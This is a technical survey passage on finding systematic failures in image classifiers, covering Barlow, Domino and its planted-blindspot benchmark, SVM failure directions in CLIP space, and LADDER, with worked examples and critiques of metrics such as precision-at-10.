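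Both leaves have error rates below 50%, so anyone using the tree to predict failures would predict success for every purse. Singla and colleagues accept this because they want to describe where errors concentrate. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead uses interpretable features to predict failures. It splits the internal activity of CLIP-type models into 49,152 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a small number of active features. A five-layer network then predicts failure from the 300 most active features. On ImageNet images, including corrupted and deliberately manipulated ones, it separated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.814. Failures were associated with weaker class-specific features, much as in the purse rule, but the five-layer network does not produce a rule that an engineer can read.

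Singla and colleagues measured how often Barlow finds a strong rule by checking the top leaf for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A leaf counted if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the base rate and it held more than 20% of the errors. For the standard classifier with images grouped by label, 59.6% of classes met both criteria with one split and 90.0% did with trees of depth three. With images grouped by prediction, the figures were 21.1% and 64.9%.

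Deeper trees have an advantage on the ALER because Barlow measures it on the same images it used to grow the tree. The ALER never falls when a leaf splits, even if the split only captures noise. When Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on planted blindspots, Barlow found the fewest (43% in synthetic images and 9% in photographs).

### Spurious and overemphasised features

Singla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of problem that a rule can reveal. A spurious correlation involves a feature that often appears with the class but has no causal connection to it, such as food in images of plates. An overemphasised feature belongs to the class, but the classifier relies on it so heavily that classification fails when the feature is absent, despite other evidence in the image.

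The table shows some of the rules for the standard classifier. The researchers named the features after looking at the visualisations.

| Class | Grouping | Condition | Base error rate | Error rate in leaf | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | Label | Low "buckle" | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Syringe | Prediction | Low "measurements" | 20.2% | 35.2% | 48.9% |
| Baseball | Label | Low "stitch pattern" | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97.1% |
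| Monastery | Label | Low "greenery" | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35.4% |
| Rhodesian ridgeback | Prediction | Low "dog collar" | 20.9% | 31.8% | 45.6% |
| Maillot | Label | High "water" | 65.9% | 75.6% | 48.2% |
| Tiger cat | Label | Low "face close-up" | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |

Greenery and dog collars are spurious features, since a monastery can stand on bare rock and a ridgeback doesn't have to wear a collar. Singla and colleagues suggest adding training images of monasteries in other settings and of ridgebacks without collars. They consider buckles and syringe markings overemphasised, and suggest masking these features in training images so that the network has to learn from the rest of the object.

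Barlow cannot tell causal features from merely correlated ones, and people may disagree about which is which. The paper's introduction treats the buckle as causally related to being a purse, but a later section calls it "correlated, not causal". Stitching is a clearer case, because it is part of what a baseball looks like. The classifier missed 30.3% of baseballs when the stitching feature was low and only about 0.5% when it was high.

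### Correlation and cause

The purse rule shows that errors are more common among images with a low value on one feature, but not that adding a buckle would prevent them. Because the feature is averaged over the whole image, a distant purse can score low even if it has a buckle, and small objects are often harder to recognise. Purses without buckles may also look more like other kinds of bag. The researchers saw no buckles in randomly chosen failures from the leaf, but the correctly classified purses in that leaf may have had none either.

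The absence of a rule also doesn't show that a classifier is free of spurious correlations. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, point out that Barlow finds nothing when a classifier relies on a spurious feature but still classifies the images correctly. They chose five important features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, 1,160 in all, and asked crowd workers whether each one was part of the object. The workers judged 160 to be spurious. Singla and Feizi then added noise only where a given feature was active and measured the effect on a standard ResNet-50.

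The network was 95.4% accurate on drakes (male ducks), so Barlow would have had few errors to analyze. Adding noise to spurious regions such as the water cut accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to parts of the bird, such as its head, cut accuracy by at most 4.6. This test is much better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed one part of the image and kept the rest nearly the same.

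*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates such experiments. An agent built on a language model proposes an attribute, generates and edits images with and without it, and compares the classifier's scores. If the scores do not differ as expected, the agent revises its hypothesis and tries again, usually finishing within two to four rounds. For example, it found that CLIP's image network recognises teachers by their classroom backgrounds. Barlow could supply the hypothesis for a similar test on purses, which would edit the buckle out of a photograph and check whether the classifier's score falls.

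### Training images and faulty labels

Singla and colleagues ran their main analysis on ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 images per class, while the validation set has 50. At the same error rate, 50 purse images would give only about 15 errors to explain. But the classifier was trained on the images they analyzed, so 41.79% is not an estimate of its error rate on new images of purses without buckles.

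Faulty labels are another concern, because if a network still misclassifies an image after training on it, the label may be wrong. The rule for tiger cats has the largest increase in error rate in the table, from 49.7% to 87.5%. ImageNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat. However, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found many actual tigers in the class, as they report in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, classified 23.8% of the class's training images as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. The published error rates imply that Barlow's high-error leaf contains about 25% of the class. The leaf may therefore consist largely of tigers, although the similar sizes do not prove it.

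The maillot rule is doubtful for a different reason. ImageNet has two classes whose names include "maillot", one defined as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the other as a one-piece swimsuit. Some of the errors may simply be confusions between the two.

### How well people understood the features

Singla and colleagues tested the visualisations on 312 crowd workers. They took 60 classes from each of the two groupings and visualised the ten features most informative about failure for each class, which gave 1,200 visualisations. About five workers described each feature and rated how easy it was to describe and how confident they felt. Both average ratings were above 3 for more than 800 features. Workers chose the heatmap as the most helpful view in 43% of answers, the feature attack in 18%, both in 32% and neither in 7%.

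People did not always correctly describe features that were considered easy to describe. The paper lists a spider feature among its easy examples, but the descriptions of it included "branching forms", "shoes" and "exotic arachnid". The study also did not compare robust features with ordinary ones. The researchers did that themselves, by eye, on five classes.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a stricter test, in which people saw reference images for one unit of a network and judged which of two new photographs activated it more. Computer-generated reference images helped significantly more when they came from a robust ResNet-50 than from a standard one, but real photographs were still far more helpful. For two non-robust networks, the researchers also replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly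 less extreme ones, and people did much worse.

Barlow illustrates each feature with extreme examples but may set the threshold near the middle of the range. For example, about 47% of purses fall below the buckle threshold. Someone who recognises a buckle in the top six images may still not know what an image just below the threshold looks like.

Singla and colleagues tested Barlow with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft. In one-hour sessions, each participant looked at two decision trees for a robust ResNet-50, the first from a set with easily described features and the second chosen at random. All 14 could describe the features of at least one tree, and ten could describe both. The other four saw features that mixed concepts, such as sky and wires, or could not tell how a feature's value related to its appearance.

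Participants noticed several suspicious features, including one in the seat belt tree that appeared to detect hair, and most often proposed collecting more data. For tiger cats, one engineer suggested checking whether most of the training images had green backgrounds and, if so, adding more varied photographs. If nearly a quarter of the images in that class actually show tigers, adding photographs would not correct their labels. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the proposed fixes worked.

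## Domino: image–text embeddings and a test on 1,235 settings

Barlow relies on people to look at images and name the features in its rules. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, suggests a description for each group of images it returns. It embeds the images with a network trained on images and text together, clusters them taking the classifier's errors into account, and searches a long list for the phrase that best distinguishes each cluster from the rest of its class. It needs the classifier's predictions but not its internal features, so it also works on classifiers available only as an online service.

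To test Domino, the same researchers built a benchmark of 1,235 classifiers, each with a blindspot they had planted. Earlier tests had covered a few known subclasses or had relied on people judging whether the returned images made sense.

### Embedding the images

For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–text pairs. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected that a network that learned from text would place images close together when they share a concept people have words for.

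CLIP is likely to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so Domino uses two substitutes trained on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. These came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 X-rays from one medical centre. One substitute follows CLIP's training procedure, and the other follows ConVIRT, an earlier procedure designed for medical images. For EEGs, which record electrical activity in the brain, Domino uses a similar network trained on 6,254 recordings and the neurologists' reports on them. A developer in another specialised field would need a comparable set of images and text to train on, but the images being tested need no captions.

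### Clustering with labels and predictions

Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more number often failed to make a Gaussian mixture model take errors into account, probably because a single number has little influence among so many others.

Domino instead describes each cluster by three things: a Gaussian cloud for the embeddings, the share of images with each true label, and the share with each predicted label. Let image $i$ have embedding $z_i$, true label $y_i$ and predicted label $\hat{y}_i$, and let $P(j)$ be the weight of cluster $j$. The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that maximise the log-likelihood

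$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(j)\, P(z_i \mid j)\, P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid j)^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. The example again has two clusters of equal weight, with densities of 0.3 and 0.1 at the position of an image showing a car that the classifier missed. In both clusters 90% of the images show cars, but the classifier predicts "car" for 90% of the images in the first cluster and only 30% in the second.

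- With $\gamma = 0$, only the position matters, and the first cluster keeps its 75%.
- With $\gamma = 1$, the first cluster gets 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027 and the second gets 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063, so the image belongs to the second with probability 70%.
- With $\gamma = 10$, it belongs to the second almost with certainty.

Domino therefore groups errors of the same kind when $\gamma$ is high, even if the images look different, and groups images that look alike when $\gamma$ is low, even if the classifier handles them well. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 in their benchmark and advise users to lower it if the groups seem incoherent and to raise it if the classifier does well on them. The choice makes a large difference. When Plumb and colleagues tuned Domino on synthetic images, the share of true blindspots it found was 0.48 with $\gamma = 5$, 0.72 with $\gamma = 10$ and 0.60 with $\gamma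 = 20$. They could measure this only because they already knew the true blindspots, which a developer would not.

The result also depends on how the clusters are initialized. Starting from k-means produced clusters that mixed false positives (images wrongly assigned to a class) with correct predictions. Domino therefore starts from the confusion matrix, a table of image counts for each combination of true and predicted label. Each cluster begins with images almost entirely from one cell of this table, such as cars the classifier missed.

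Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those where the distribution of predictions differs most from the distribution of true labels. A cluster with equal numbers of missed cars and false alarms would show no difference, so this ranking works only if most clusters contain one main type of error. Spotlight cannot separate the two types this way because it measures errors only by their loss, which can be the same for a missed car and a false alarm.

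### Finding a phrase for each group

The phrases come from a list that the user prepares. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most common words in English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of …". For CelebA, they wrote thirty templates, had a language model fill in the blanks and kept the 10,000 most plausible of 100,000 phrases. For X-rays and EEGs, they used text from physicians' reports.

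Domino averages the embeddings of the images in a group, giving more weight to those that belong to it more clearly. If it simply looked for the phrase closest to this average, the answer would usually be the name of the class, such as "car". It therefore subtracts the average embedding of the most common class in the group. If $\bar{z}_{\text{group}}$ and $\bar{z}_{\text{class}}$ are the two averages and $t$ is the embedding of a phrase, Domino chooses the phrase with the highest value of

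$$t \cdot (\bar{z}_{\text{group}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}}).$$

In an invented example with two dimensions, the average embedding is (0.9, 0.1) for all cars and (0.8, 0.3) for a group of cars that the classifier misses. The difference is (−0.1, 0.2).

| Phrase | Embedding | Score without subtraction | Score with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a car" | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| "a photo of a dashboard" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.10 |
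| "a photo of a road" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.46 | −0.20 |

The subtraction changes the winning phrase from "car" to "dashboard". But the winning phrase now describes how the group differs from its class, and may not describe the images themselves. If the list included "a photo of a living room" with embedding (0, 1), that phrase would score 0.20 and beat "dashboard", although the group contains no living rooms. This could explain why, in a test by Konforti and colleagues, Domino's procedure described a group of misclassified women as "man". The classifier took these women for men, so subtracting the average embedding of women from theirs could well leave a direction that points towards men.

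*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same subtraction, but to every image before clustering, to shift the embedding away from the main object and towards its surroundings. A vision-language model then describes each cluster in five words from a collage of its images, so the description no longer depends on a prepared list.

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues used the method to test how well a publicly available ResNet-18 recognised cars in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The model had an AUC of 99.77% and made 155 errors at the usual threshold. They found it hard to see any pattern by scrolling through these errors. Domino returned groups that they identified as car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, and one group with no apparent theme. For this audit they raised $\gamma$ to 40 and used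 60 clusters.

They confirmed the themes only by looking at the returned images, so they did not establish how well the network performs on car interiors in general. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* adds that the importance of such a finding depends on how the model is used. A company that makes self-driving cars may not care about errors on photographs of car interiors, but a sports broadcaster would care about errors on racing cars.

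### How the benchmark plants blindspots

Each test case, or setting, consists of a set of labelled images, a classifier, and a record of which images belong to the planted blindspot. The discovery method receives the images, their class labels and the classifier's predictions, but not the record. The researchers built the settings from datasets with detailed annotations. ImageNet's classes form a hierarchy, CelebA has labels for 40 attributes of each face, and MIMIC-CXR has labels for 14 conditions. The researchers chose three kinds of blindspot based on a survey of failures reported in earlier research.

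In **rare** settings, a subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. Published examples include darker-skinned faces in commercial gender classifiers and household objects from low-income countries in object recognition.

In a **correlation** setting, the class label tends to occur with another attribute, and the classifier learns to rely on that attribute. The blindspot consists of the images where the label and the attribute disagree, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain. The researchers created correlations between 0.2 and 0.8 by leaving out some images.

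In a **noisy label** setting, between 1% and 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong. This can happen naturally when annotators from one country label street signs in another, or when an automatic labelling rule works only on images from certain scanners.

In one correlation setting, the task is to detect neckties in CelebA, and the researchers set the correlation between neckties and eyeglasses to 0.8. If half of 1,000 people wear neckties and half wear glasses, a correlation of 0.8 means that 450 wear both, 450 wear neither, 50 wear only a necktie and 50 wear only glasses. The classifier trained on the real images correctly recognised 99.1% of people without a necktie, but only about half of those who wore glasses. The ten images that Domino ranked highest in one of its groups all showed people with glasses and no necktie, and Domino's phrases for the group described them correctly.

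The settings with trained classifiers break down as follows.

| Kind of blindspot | Photographs | Chest X-rays | EEGs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 177 | 15 | 10 | 202 |
| Correlation | 520 | 176 | 10 | 706 |
| Noisy label | 287 | 30 | 10 | 327 |

A trained classifier qualified for the test only if its accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted blindspot than elsewhere. But the classifier may also have blindspots that nobody planted. If a discovery method returned one of these, the benchmark would count that as a failure, even though the method had found a real blindspot.

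The researchers therefore also simulated classifiers by drawing predictions at random. For photographs, a simulated classifier is right 40% of the time on images in the blindspot and 75% of the time on the rest. For X-rays and EEGs, these rates are 40% and 80%. The errors outside the blindspot follow no pattern, so the planted blindspot is very probably the only one. But a simulated classifier has no features of its own to test, and the accuracy gap of 35 or 40 points makes its blindspot easier to find than many real ones. Domino often scored higher with simulated classifiers than with trained ones.

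The score is precision-at-10. Each group ranks the images by how strongly they belong to it. If $T_j$ is the set of the ten top-ranked images in group $j$ and $\Psi$ is the planted blindspot, the score for a setting is

$$\max_j \frac{|T_j \cap \Psi|}{10}.$$

If eight of the top ten images in the best-matching group belong to the blindspot, the score is 0.8. The researchers fit each method on one set of images and compute the score on another, so a method cannot do well by memorising individual errors.

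### Which parts of Domino helped

Domino found the planted blindspot in 36% of the 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

To measure the effect of the embedding, Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's clustering and changed only the network that embeds the images. On photographs with simulated classifiers, CLIP had an average precision-at-10 of 0.570. BiT, which was trained without text, scored 9 points lower, and a network with random weights 23 points lower. Since even random weights scored about 0.34, a good part of the score must come from the labels and predictions, or from simple visual similarity. On X-rays, ConVIRT scored 0.765 and BiT 0.695.

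With photographs and trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points. These results support using a large external network, but they do not show that text improves the clusters for trained classifiers. On correlation blindspots, the classifier's own features came much closer, and with X-rays they were competitive. This fits the argument that a classifier must represent an attribute to rely on it. Later comparisons differ on which embedding is best.

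In a second experiment, the researchers gave every method the same image–text embeddings and compared the clustering algorithms. On rare and noisy-label blindspots in photographs, Domino averaged 0.639, about twice the average of GEORGE, the next best method. The researchers ran Spotlight for 1,000 steps per group instead of the 5,000 its designers had used, which may have lowered its score.

In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) reran several methods on 886 publicly available settings from the benchmark. Domino scored 36.2% on correlation, 52.5% on rare and 51.7% on noisy-label blindspots, ahead of Spotlight and PlaneSpot on all three but behind their new method. Eyuboglu and colleagues had reported that rare blindspots were generally the hardest to find, but Domino did best on them here. Which kinds are harder to find evidently depends on which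 settings are included and how a method is run.

Domino's descriptions did fairly well on photographs. Among thousands of phrases, it ranked the blindspot's exact name or a synonym first for 34.7% of rare, 41.0% of correlation and 39.0% of noisy-label blindspots. The name was in the top ten for 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7%, respectively. But a correct name did not guarantee an accurate group. Domino achieved both in only 45 of the 520 correlation settings with photographs, counting a name as correct if it was among the top five phrases and a group as accurate if more than 80% of its top 25 images belonged to the blindspot. Eyuboglu and colleagues left tests of how people use the groups and descriptions to later work.

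### When the confusion matrix is enough

The comparison also included a simple method that returns the cells of the confusion matrix as its groups. For a necktie classifier, these are the neckties it found, the neckties it missed, the false alarms and the people it correctly recognised as having no necktie. The method uses no embedding, yet it beat Domino on correlation blindspots in photographs and also did well on them in X-rays and EEGs.

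The imagined group of 1,000 people shows why. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts a necktie for half of the 50 people who wear only glasses, and for 1% of the 450 who wear neither. That makes about 30 false alarms, 25 of them from the blindspot. Ten false alarms picked at random would include eight or nine from the blindspot, without any clustering. Random picks may include few images from a rare blindspot, because a rare subclass may contribute only a small share of the errors in its cell.

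Domino starts from this same split, so in these settings its clustering seems to make the groups worse. Correlations account for 706 of the 1,235 settings, or 57%, so the benchmark gives most weight to the kind of blindspot for which the simplest method can do better. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that examining the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. A developer would still have to notice that most of the people in the false alarms wear glasses, because the simple method doesn't describe its groups in words.

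In 2026, Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on chest X-rays, using Domino's mixture model and the same three kinds of blindspot. Their baseline was the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute. The results for Domino with image embeddings were as follows.

| Kind of blindspot | Domino's precision-at-10 | Share among all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.567 | 0.472 |
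| Rare | 0.621 | 0.301 |
| Noisy label | 0.667 | 0.672 |

Clustering doubled the score for rare blindspots, helped somewhat with correlations and made no difference with noisy labels. The scores slightly overstate Domino's performance because Liu and colleagues counted only the best of up to five groups in each run. The clusters were unstable with noisy labels because the planted blindspot made up only 20% of the test images, and errors on other images outnumbered those in it. All versions of the method improved when the researchers raised that share to 30%.

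### The limits of precision-at-10

A group can score perfectly on precision-at-10 while covering only a small part of the blindspot. Plumb and colleagues noticed this in examples that Eyuboglu and colleagues had presented as successes. The returned images showed smiling women when the planted blindspot was "smiling people", and men wearing glasses when it was "people wearing glasses". Every smiling woman is a smiling person, so the precision is perfect, but a developer who looked at the images could wrongly conclude that the classifier treats men and women differently.

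Avoiding this mistake requires measuring recall as well as precision. Zhang et al. explain that researchers seldom report recall because a method may split one blindspot into several groups or merge several blindspots into one, so the result depends on the rule for matching groups to blindspots. Konforti and colleagues argue that splitting can even be useful. If a classifier fails on blond men, for instance, separate groups of young men and men with rosy cheeks might reveal two different problems. This is a fair point for someone looking for causes, but someone who sees only one of the groups may still draw too narrow a conclusion.

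The first ten images in a group may also be unrepresentative of the rest. When Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on a standard classifier for Waterbirds, the average precision-at-10 was 0.53, but only 5% of all the images in the matched groups belonged to the true blindspots. The two figures were much closer on CelebA, at 0.61 and 0.49.

The score also depends on how common the blindspot is in the images under test, since even a random choice scores higher when more of the images belong to it. This may be why results for the same method vary so much. Zhang et al. report a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, nearly twice the figure from Konforti and colleagues. Konforti and colleagues replaced the official validation images with a sample of the training images because the official set has a higher proportion of birds on mismatched backgrounds.

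Finally, the score counts only the best-matching group. A method that returned one good group and nine meaningless ones would score as well as one that returned only the good group, although its user would have to inspect all ten without knowing which to trust. Counting false alarms would require a complete list of the classifier's blindspots, which the benchmark does not have for trained classifiers. Plumb and colleagues also point out that each classifier has only one planted blindspot, so a high score is little evidence of how well a method separates several.

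## Failure as a direction: separating errors from successes in image–text space

Domino divides images into clusters and picks out the clusters with unusual errors. In 2022, Jain and colleagues proposed a simpler approach that takes one class at a time and looks for the single direction in CLIP space that best separates the images a classifier gets wrong from those it gets right. If the classifier recognises old men but often misjudges old women, the direction for the class "old" should run between women and men.

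### One direction for each class

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest possible gap on either side. If no flat boundary separates them completely, training allows some points on the wrong side, with a penalty for each.

Jain and colleagues embed the held-out images of one class with CLIP, standardise the coordinates and scale each vector to length 1. Let $z_i$ be the resulting vector for image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the classifier got the image right and −1 if it got it wrong. The SVM solves

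$$\min_{w,b} \; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - c_i(w \cdot z_i + b)\right).$$

The vector $w$ is the direction, $b$ shifts the boundary along it, and $C$ sets how heavily mistakes count. Errors are usually rarer than successes, so the procedure gives them more weight to make both sets count equally.

Each image has a decision value, $h(z) = w \cdot z + b$, which is proportional to its signed distance from the boundary. The SVM flags images with negative values as likely errors. Sorting by this value ranks the class's images from hardest to easiest. The classifier's confidence also gives a ranking, but two images can have low confidence for unrelated reasons. The SVM's linear boundary can capture only a simple pattern, so images at the same end of its ranking should have something in common.

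The SVM's accuracy on held-out images measures how consistent the failures are. Jain and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the SVM's accuracy on the classifier's successes and its accuracy on the classifier's errors. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, an SVM that always predicted success would have an ordinary accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. A score well above 50% means the errors share a pattern that carries over to new images.

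### Captions and generated images

CLIP also embeds text, so the same direction can rank captions. Jain and colleagues start with a general reference caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific ones. If $r$ and $t$ are the embeddings of the reference and a specific caption, they score the difference

$$d_t = \frac{t - r}{\lVert t - r \rVert}$$

and choose the caption with the most negative $h(d_t)$. Domino matches its phrases to the average of a group of images, whereas this procedure matches them to the direction itself.

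The captions for faces combined three adjectives, three nouns and 33 endings such as "who has a smile", which gave 297 captions. The top caption for errors in the class "old" was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". It correctly points to women, but no image with the label "old" should show a young woman, so a developer who took the caption literally would look for the wrong faces. A caption can score highly because it lies in the direction of the errors, even if it fits no image in the class.

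A diffusion model that accepts CLIP vectors as input can generate images along the direction. Jain and colleagues rotated the embedding of the reference caption slightly towards $-w$ to get harder images and towards $w$ to get easier ones. For a classifier of everyday objects, the hard images of cats showed white cats on grass. Across the ten classes, the classifier did worst on the hard images and best on the easy ones. This is stronger evidence than a ranking of existing photographs, because the direction predicted how the classifier would do on new images.

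### Tests with known biases

For their main test, Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell old faces from young ones on a subset of CelebA. The subset contained four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the SVMs flagged.

The comparison with 33% overstates the result. The accuracies published for the four groups imply that about 71% of the classifier's errors came from old women and young men, so the SVMs improved on a random sample of errors by about 18 percentage points, not 56. The SVMs also identified these groups more reliably than did the classifier's confidence, two methods that train a deliberately biased or undertrained classifier, and Domino. However, Jain and colleagues limited Domino to two clusters, while its designers used 25.

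Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (*FACTS*, 2023) got the opposite ranking when they scored both methods by precision-at-10. The SVM method scored 0.9 on Waterbirds and 0.7 on blond men in CelebA, while Domino scored 1.0 and 0.9. Both methods work well when a class has one severe blindspot, and which one scores higher seems to depend on the set-up.

The SVMs in the face experiment also benefited from a validation set balanced by gender, which a developer unaware of the bias could not build. When Jain and colleagues used a validation set with the same four-to-one imbalance as the training set, the SVMs had fewer minority faces to learn from but still found the gender pattern. They also varied the imbalance from one-to-one to eight-to-one, and the SVMs' balanced accuracy rose as the imbalance grew.

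The choice of embedding mattered more. Features from a network trained on ImageNet did almost as well as CLIP's, but with the classifier's own features, the SVM largely reproduced the classifier's confidence. It predicted success on every training image, including those of old women, because the classifier had fitted them all.

A second test used rare subclasses instead of a misleading attribute. In each of the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, the researchers removed 75% of the training images of one subclass, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The SVM then ranked the names of the five subclasses as candidate captions, placing the rare one first in 16 of the 20 classes and in the top two in 19. Random guessing would rank it first in about four. The test was somewhat easy, because the researchers had chosen subclasses on which an earlier network did badly, and because the right answer was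 always one of the five candidates.

Developers can't fix every pattern that an SVM finds by rebalancing the data. Jain and colleagues also added random noise to half of the ImageNet test images, which lowered accuracy to 43.0% on the noisy images, compared with 48.9% overall. The SVMs identified noisy images more reliably than confidence did, but the hardest images of tench, a fish, still included some that seemed hard because of the fish's position.

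### Everyday photographs and X-rays

Jain and colleagues then looked for blindspots that nobody had planted. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-18 was 93% accurate and made few errors, so they concentrated on a weaker model trained on only 20% of the training images. The captions for the hard images described white cats on grass and black dogs, while those for the easy images described brown cats and indoor dogs. On ImageNet, the direction for red wolves varied with coat colour, and the one for tench varied with whether a person was holding the fish.

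To check the captions, the researchers gathered the test images closest to each one in CLIP space, whether or not the classifier had labelled them correctly. On both datasets, accuracy was lower for images near the hard captions than for those near the easy ones. Any group that a discovery method returns needs a similar check, but here the researchers used CLIP both to help choose the captions and to select the matching images, so an error in CLIP could affect both steps. They displayed some of the matching images to show that they fitted their captions.

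Captions found for one ResNet-18 on ImageNet also identified images that were hard for a second ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. These blindspots therefore seem to come more from the images and labels than from any one network.

On ChestX-ray14, the SVM ranked images by how hard they were for a classifier of effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among patients without effusion, the images it ranked hardest were blurry and dim. Many were anterior–posterior X-rays, taken from the front. The usual posterior–anterior X-ray, taken from behind, is clearer, but the patient has to be well enough to stand.

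| Images labelled "no effusion" | Share taken from the front |
|---|---|
| All | 38.2% |
| Misclassified | 55.4% |
| Flagged by the SVM | 59.8% |

The classifier got 12.6% of these patients wrong. Given the shares in the table, its error rate was about 18% on frontal X-rays and 9% on the rest. The blindspot is real, but the share of frontal X-rays was barely higher among the images the SVM flagged than among the classifier's errors. The SVM also flagged 28.1% of the images, more than twice as many as the classifier got wrong, so most of its flags were false alarms.

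For patients with effusion, the pattern reversed and X-rays from the front were easy, as one would expect if the classifier treats the position as a sign of illness. For a classifier of lung masses, however, X-rays from the front were hard among patients who had a mass.

### What extra training data gained

A direction can also be used to select training data. On the face dataset, Jain and colleagues retrained the classifier after doubling the weight of every training image that the SVMs flagged. For comparison, they used the true gender labels to double the weight of all images of old women and young men.

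| Group | Original | Flagged images doubled | True minority doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Old women | 54.2% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| Young women | 91.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| Overall | 79.5% | 79.6% | 79.7% |

The SVMs achieved most of the gain possible with the true labels, but that gain was small. After retraining, the classifier was still more than 30 points worse on each minority group than on the majority group of the same age.

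On CIFAR-100, the researchers held back 40% of the training images as a pool of extra data. For each class, they then added the pool images with the most negative decision values to the training set. This raised accuracy on the rare subclasses more than adding random images or those with the lowest confidence. With 100 extra images per class, overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% for random images and 71.6% for low-confidence ones.

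If a developer has no such pool, a diffusion model can generate images from the hard captions. Jain and colleagues generated 100 images for each CIFAR-10 class from prompts such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", then retrained the classifier's last layer. This improved accuracy on the real photographs closest to the hard captions more than using generic generated images did. But overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%, slightly below the 78.4% with generic images.

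### LADDER: hypotheses from a language model

The SVM method can name a blindspot only if someone has put a suitable caption on the list. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2025) use a language model to suggest what the list should contain. According to an earlier version, *LADDER* (2024), the method avoids clusters because they can be incoherent, and fixed lists of attributes because they can lack the attribute that explains the errors.

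LADDER works on one class at a time, in four steps:

1. Learn a map from the classifier's own features to an image–text space such as CLIP's, so that the mapped features of an image land near the embedding of that image.
2. Average the mapped features of the images the classifier got right, and subtract the average for those it got wrong. Retrieve the sentences whose embeddings best match the difference, from a collection of captions or medical reports.
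3. Give these sentences to a language model and ask which attributes the classifier may depend on.
4. Test each attribute by scoring how well every image matches it, dividing the images at a threshold, and comparing the classifier's accuracy on the two sides.

If $u_i$ is the mapped feature vector of image $i$, the difference in step 2 is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}(u_i \mid \text{right}) - \operatorname{mean}(u_i \mid \text{wrong}).$$

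The retrieved sentences therefore describe what the successes have and the errors lack. If a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, the retrieved radiology report sentences should mention drains. The language model can then propose "chest drain" as an attribute, and the fourth step checks whether accuracy is lower on pneumothorax images without a drain. In Zhang et al., a language model also proposes hypotheses for statistical testing, but about errors in locating and outlining objects.

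Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER with more than 200 classifiers on three datasets of photographs and three of medical images (chest X-rays and mammograms). They found that it consistently outperformed earlier methods at finding biases and at reducing them through retraining on automatically assigned attribute labels. For discovery, however, they compared it only with Domino and FACTS, not with the SVM method, so it is hard to tell how much the language model adds beyond what a single direction and a good list of captions can do.

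The test in the fourth step is a safeguard, since a language model can easily suggest something plausible but wrong. But the test still depends on the image–text model to judge which images have the attribute. This leaves LADDER open to Konforti and colleagues' general objection that outside models can introduce their own biases.

### Two blindspots in one class

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only the most prominent failure in each class. The consequences can be worse than an incomplete list of failures. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 photographs of dogs, and one coordinate $x$ of the embedding records the lighting. It classifies all 80 photographs in ordinary light ($x = 0$) correctly, but misclassifies 10 very dark ones ($x = -1$) and 10 overexposed ones ($x = 1$).

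Both blindspots are perfectly consistent, but no single direction leads from the successes to both. Moving the boundary to catch one set of errors puts the other further onto the side of the successes. The two effects cancel exactly, so the SVM learns $w = 0$ and gives every image the same decision value. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, which would normally suggest that the errors have no pattern.

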